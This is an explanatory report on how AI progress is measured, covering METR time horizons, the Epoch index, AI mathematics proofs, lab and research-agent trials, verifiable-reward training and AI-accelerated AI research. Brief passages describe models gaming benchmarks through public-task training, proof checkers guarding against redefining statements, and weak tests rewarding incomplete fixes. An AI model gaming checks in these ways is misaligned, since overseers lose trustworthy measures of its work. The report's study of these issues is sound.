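Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's assumption that a task gets steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of its human time grows. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. But GPT-4 started at about four minutes, inside the flat stretch, so part of the growth since 2023 was probably easier to achieve than it looks. The doublings since early 2025 were harder because they came beyond that stretch, where difficulty rises with task length.

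### Few long tasks, and mostly software

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid measured time. METR calculates that four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, which is still a wide margin. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones also tend to be too high, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR's rough correction for the noise would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, to between seven and nine hours.

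With so few tasks, a handful can decide a result. In the first suite, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025, according to the LessWrong critique *how to game the metr plot*. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar material, even by accident. One might suspect this of Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the public tasks. Almost all of the difference comes from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set where the goal is to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks and noted that the model is unusually good at optimisation in general. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in a small set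 of tasks.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He objects to an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people and to unrealistic tasks. The first objection mostly concerns the level of the horizons, since timing faster or slower people would shift them all together. The second is harder to answer, because each task is self-contained, a program can mark it, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR's own researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. The people METR timed were also new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who already knows the code might do the same job much faster.

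Other fields can have very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons doubled every two to six months for science questions, mathematics and software. Horizons in mathematics and software were broadly similar. For tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and click, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor visual perception. A METR researcher puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

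In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% success threshold a low bar and says the task suite still leaves plenty of room for improvement at 80%. He is right that many jobs need much higher success rates, and METR itself notes that some need 98% or more. But METR's 80% horizons are probably too low, because the same failures on easy tasks that inflate the 50% horizon lower the 80% one. Other reasonable curves give recent models 80% horizons up to twice as long. Nobody can currently measure horizons at higher success rates. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR thinks measuring it would require around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

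### Tasks from inside AI companies

OpenAI has begun to publish agents' success rates on tasks its own researchers give them, grouped by how long a person would need. According to the iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), success rose between March and the autumn of 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

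Fitting METR's curve to those two bands gives a rough horizon for real work. If each band counts as a single task length in the middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates rest on two points per date, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the rise may not come from better models alone.

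The technology writer Naam analyses the data in more detail in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he also gets 16 minutes at an 80% success rate for OpenAI, and about nine minutes for Google, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. He concludes that real-world progress is far slower than the benchmark suggests. The rough calculation above is consistent with his conclusion at the 80% success rate. At 50%, though, the horizon more than doubled in about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. The agents have become much more likely to finish a hard task at least some of the time, but not much more reliable on easier ones.

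METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), addresses some of these complaints by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

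### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. A score of 40% on a benchmark that most models fail therefore counts for more than 40% on an easy one. The index can compare models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests, so it can continue after old benchmarks saturate.

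Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR's method belongs to the same family as Epoch's, but METR ties its scale to human working time. Epoch does not, so it can include benchmarks on which nobody has timed a person. But its unit has no meaning outside the index, so a gain of ten points does not translate directly into hours of work.

Epoch found that the best score on its index began to rise faster after April 2024. Since late 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one about every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's figure of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems,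 because the rule was derived from models that METR had already measured.

The ECI is more useful as a check on sudden jumps. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview then looked like another jump on METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. This makes it more likely that at least some of the jump came from METR running out of hard tasks.

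The pace of progress can change inside one company even when the best public models improve at a steady rate. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted report on Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. Naam replies that much of the acceleration in public models was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Both may be right, because a company that starts behind can speed up for a while without moving the frontier any faster. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

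Even the highest index scores are a poor guide to whether a model can do somebody's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

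## Science and mathematics: examinations, proofs and laboratory work

Most science benchmarks consist of questions that people have already answered. AI systems now do very well on them, and since the spring of 2026 they have also proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. The evidence from laboratories and open-ended research is thinner and much less favourable, so high benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much AI will speed up research as a whole.

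### Examinations

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a search engine would be of little help. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The best score was 36% in 2023 and is now around 95%, which leaves little room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on this exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

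FrontierMath problems can take a specialist hours or days, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. The rise from 19% to 88% covers only the first three of the benchmark's four tiers. Tier 4 problems are closer to research. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so a single score can understate what a model is sometimes able to do. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems the company has seen. OpenAI now says its models have saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, which is why it gives them unsolved problems instead.

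The First Proof project falls between an examination and research. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own work that they had solved without publishing the proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how the organisers ran four AI systems on the second set of problems and sent the 39 written proofs to thirty expert referees, who did not know which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged novelty, citations and clarity, which no automatic test measures.

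### Open problems on a fixed budget

An AI model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that is still open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten more long-standing problems.

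The mathematician Terence Tao has objected that most evidence of this kind comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce successes but don't disclose failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. People may have guided the system, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found published solutions that the website listing the problems had missed.

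Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs that website, worked with Epoch AI on a fairer test. The site lists 1,217 problems by Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Many are obscure and turn out to be easy once somebody tries. Bloom chose the 68 he considered most difficult and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard.

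Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and no internet access or human help. It must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, including the small ones that ordinary proofs leave for a trained reader to fill in. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms.

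GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra solved three more when Epoch AI gave it more attempts with larger budgets.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
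| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time it tried, so luck had little effect on its official score. Each success on the other three cost more than $300, so the score depends on the budget limit. Spending more did not help with the remaining problems, which make up most of the list, and another 172 attempts solved none of them. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

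The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. The written disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

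Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. Bloom fixed the list before any of the problems were solved, so the 17 are better evidence of progress than examples that a company picks afterwards. But OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's budget, so the figure can't be compared with Astra's two.

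### What a Lean proof certifies

Adamczewski and Bloom keep their own copy of each statement. Their checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel. A system therefore can't succeed by redefining a term or assuming the result. Unless the checking software has a bug, a mathematician can then be sure that the formal statement is true without trusting the system that proved it.

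Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, which can be difficult. For example, Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an AI agent disproved part of the problem on one reading and proved it on another, while a third remains open.

The check also does not cover the paper that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in the form of a paper and a Lean version of the proof. The problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions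 on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. A theorem that assumes more is easier to prove, so checking the Lean version does not prove the paper's version.

Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method could be studying an argument that no one has verified.

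Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. But the Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of agents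 and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

If each group settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of what it tried. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, though their difficulty presumably varied widely, and a group may report partial progress. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures as well, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't solve. OpenAI also has not released the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that people should regard the claim about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

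Errors started to appear within a day of the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14 to fix problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released. The true error rate could be much higher, since experts had read only a small part of the release by then.

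Less than half of the results have formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results had formal proofs when they came out. OpenAI has promised to add more, which may explain the difference. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unformalised proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

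Engadget says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more likely to be right, because OpenAI says it consulted the group on how to release the work.

Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not follow the proof when he tried to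 read it. Superinteressante republished her article as *“Matematicalipse”?*.

OpenAI arranged more outside review for its next results. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logical puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are checking the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT, according to Inc. Russia. A committee of five physicists has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize Problem, and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, so nobody outside can assess the claim for now.

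On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which mathematical expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both companies released Lean code and that Anthropic's passed three separate proof checkers. At the time, independent mathematicians had not published a full review of either proof. If both proofs are correct, at least two companies can now do work at this level.

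### Novices and robots in the laboratory

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean. A biologist has to handle living cells, notice when something has gone wrong and wait for the result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do this work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

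The participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

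With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Some of the other results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

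The chat records partly explain the weak result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People in the AI group also thought less of the AI's help as the weeks passed.

The models in this trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were also beginners. A trained biologist would be more likely to spot a wrong DNA sequence and would need less help with the manual work, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up professional research.

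The best results in experimental science come from more specialised systems. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million three-dimensional protein structures, which over 3 million researchers use. The Panel also reports that AI agents in "self-driving" chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of new materials more than tenfold. In these laboratories, software picks each experiment, robots carry it out, and the measured result guides the next choice. This method suits a search with a clear target, such as a material that conducts better, but helps much less with the slower work of finding out whether the material is durable, safe and cheap enough to use.

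### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model has already processed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

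Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Neither paper met the conference's page limit.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered on this point wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

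The agents lacked judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that no signal inside the model could work. Both began with their most ambitious idea and dropped it after a weak test. They finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

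A second AI agent reviewed each draft as a referee, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, and the experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. If they can, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and agents might improve quickly.

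Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the results do not seem specific to one system. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw almost all the same failures.

### Which steps have become faster

The speedup is clearest in proof checking, and independent experts agree that the results are sound. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs, but the work was full of errors. In September a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported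 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way, according to Quanta Magazine.

AI has also made finding proofs faster for some open problems. However, its success rate on a list of hard problems chosen in advance was low in September, and outsiders can't yet measure the rate for the newest models. In research that uses computers, agents can write the code and run the experiments. The Panel reports that using AI to screen the literature may have cut workloads by about 60% in some settings.

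There is no comparable evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile question, recognise that an approach has failed or, outside specialised laboratories, do physical experiments. Explaining results may have become harder, because mathematicians now receive proofs faster than they can read them. Software teams have the same problem with code, but they can sometimes ship a change nobody has reviewed, whereas mathematicians usually have to understand a proof before they can build on it.

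Mathematicians took up AI quickly in 2026. In April, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using it. By August the share was 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures depend on what authors disclose, so actual use may be higher.

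## Why programming and mathematics improved fastest

A computer can check code or a formal proof quickly and repeatedly. Very little laboratory work can be checked as easily. Since 2024, AI companies have used automatic checks to train their strongest models, which is probably the main reason models improved faster in programming and mathematics than in other fields. More computing power and better training methods also helped, though they improved models more generally. AI companies now also use their own models in research, which may be speeding up progress further.

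### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In the version that made chatbots helpful, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checking program instead. A common recipe, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, works like this:

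1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r, which is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group and calculates the answer's *advantage*.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights. Every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Limits on each adjustment stop the model from changing too much at once.
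5. The model moves on to new problems, and the cycle repeats.

The formula for the advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by the number of attempts when calculating the standard deviation, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does.) If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push.

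If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with equal scores contributes nothing to learning, however many of its answers were wrong.

The model can therefore learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is 90% when p is 25%, but only 8% when p is 1%, and less than 1% when p is 0.1%.

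The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake along with the correct steps.

### Which work suits the method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists signals that a computer can use as rewards, including whether an answer is correct, how many tests a program passes, whether a proof is valid, and the score in a simulator. Programming and mathematics provide many such signals. One public training set has about 17,000 mathematics problems. If a model attempts each problem eight times, one pass through the set requires 136,000 checks, which is easy when a computer only has to compare final answers.

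No biology laboratory could run 136,000 experiments for one round of training. The reward would also be unreliable, because cells can die from contamination even when the model's advice was good.

Skill at judging research questions is even harder to score, because experts disagree about which questions are worthwhile and it may take years to find out who was right. A developer could ask another model to grade the attempts, but a grader that rejected them all, like the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues used, would make every advantage zero. *Writing-Zero* (2025) is an early attempt to extend the method to writing, which also has no answer key. If AI graders become reliable, programming and mathematics will lose part of their lead.

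Even in programming, training rewards only what the tests check. A model trained on tests as weak as some of those in SWE-bench Pro would learn to write incomplete fixes. The proof checker Lean is much stricter, which makes formal mathematics unusually well suited to this kind of training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. Many of their experiments measure *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it solves problems within 256 attempts that it never solved in as many attempts before training, its abilities have probably grown.

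An influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues supports the first view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that standard training often improved pass@1 but did not expand the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This may be because, under the formula for the advantage, a model gets no learning signal from problems where every attempt fails, and those are the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The 2026 paper argues that a curriculum can get around this by choosing and ordering training tasks to help the model towards harder ones.

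*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also defends the view that training creates new abilities. It points to experiments in which pass@k rose substantially, and it argues that a model can improve at simple sub-tasks and then combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

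The example also shows that the two views can describe the same change. A researcher who gave the model 256 attempts before training would find no solution almost four times in five, and would then probably conclude that the model lacked the ability. With a few thousand attempts, they would probably conclude that it already had the ability. For someone who asks the model only once, the improvement has the same practical effect as a new ability.

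Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in an answer the improvement arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

The researchers then let the untrained model write the answers, but compared its preferred token at each step with the trained copy's. Where the two differed, about 4% of the time, they used the trained copy's token. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering about 90% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it.

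These results suggest that most of the necessary skill was already in the untrained model. But 4% of the hybrid's average answer is about 250 tokens, and choosing them well may also take skill. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. They also tried a sampling method that makes a model's likely answers even likelier. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, although Karan and Du had reported in 2025 that it came close to matching reinforcement learning on an easier set of problems. Training therefore does more than exaggerate the untrained model's preferences.

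Training also makes a model's answers more alike. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of problems, while the hybrid solved 67.5%. This fits Yue's finding that training can narrow the range of solutions a model tries.

All of Zhang's models were small, and their answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. Companies train frontier models on a much larger scale, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models because they don't have the versions from before reinforcement learning. The dispute matters for forecasts because, if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, its gains will shrink as reliability approaches 100%, and further progress will depend on better pre-training.

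### More computing and more efficient training

Reinforcement learning builds on pre-trained models, which have also improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the causes. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, though there is little public data on models since 2024.

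Developers have also learned to get more from the same computing power. Researchers usually express this as *algorithmic efficiency*. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer needs only a third as much computing to reach the same level of ability. The estimates vary widely:

| Year of estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times |
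| 2025 | Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5 times |
| 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times |
| 2025 | The entire training process | 3.5 times |
| 2026 | The entire training process | 10 times |

The estimates vary partly because they count different things. Figures for pre-training leave out reinforcement learning and other later improvements. Estimates also depend on model size, because some methods save a lot of computing in a large model and very little in a small one. Researchers infer efficiency from the progress that growth in computing can't explain, so if they underestimate how much computing a secretive company used, they overestimate its efficiency.

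The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check on estimates of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training computing grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Growth in computing of four to five times a year would then add 9 to 10.5 points, and a tripling of efficiency would add another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points is slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring the total to 24 points or more, which is much too high. The check therefore supports the lower estimates, but only weakly, because newer models in the comparison also have better methods and the 6.5 points may already include some gains in efficiency.

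Developers can also use more computing power while a model answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, because the trained model wrote out and rechecked more of its work. The trained model solved 19.3% of the problems in one attempt and 40.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. But someone has to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy with a proof checker or a good set of tests and difficult with 16 plausible research plans. Extra computing therefore helps most in fields where answers are easy to check.

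### AI used to build AI

Better models may also speed up the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this, nearly all self-reported. *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

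In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

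Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and outsiders can't check how it classified the work.

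METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is a more direct measure of how much research has sped up than the share of work led by AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR did not think growth in computing explained it.

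METR's overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Its index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR had access to internal data and staff, which makes its estimate more credible than a staff poll, but readers can't check much of it because of Anthropic's redactions.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and computing power. They multiply three quantities:

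- the return to research, which is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, which is about 6.5

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set the return to research at 1. For the loop to sustain itself, one index point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

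They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes research staff four times as productive, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and that the gain per point is rising.

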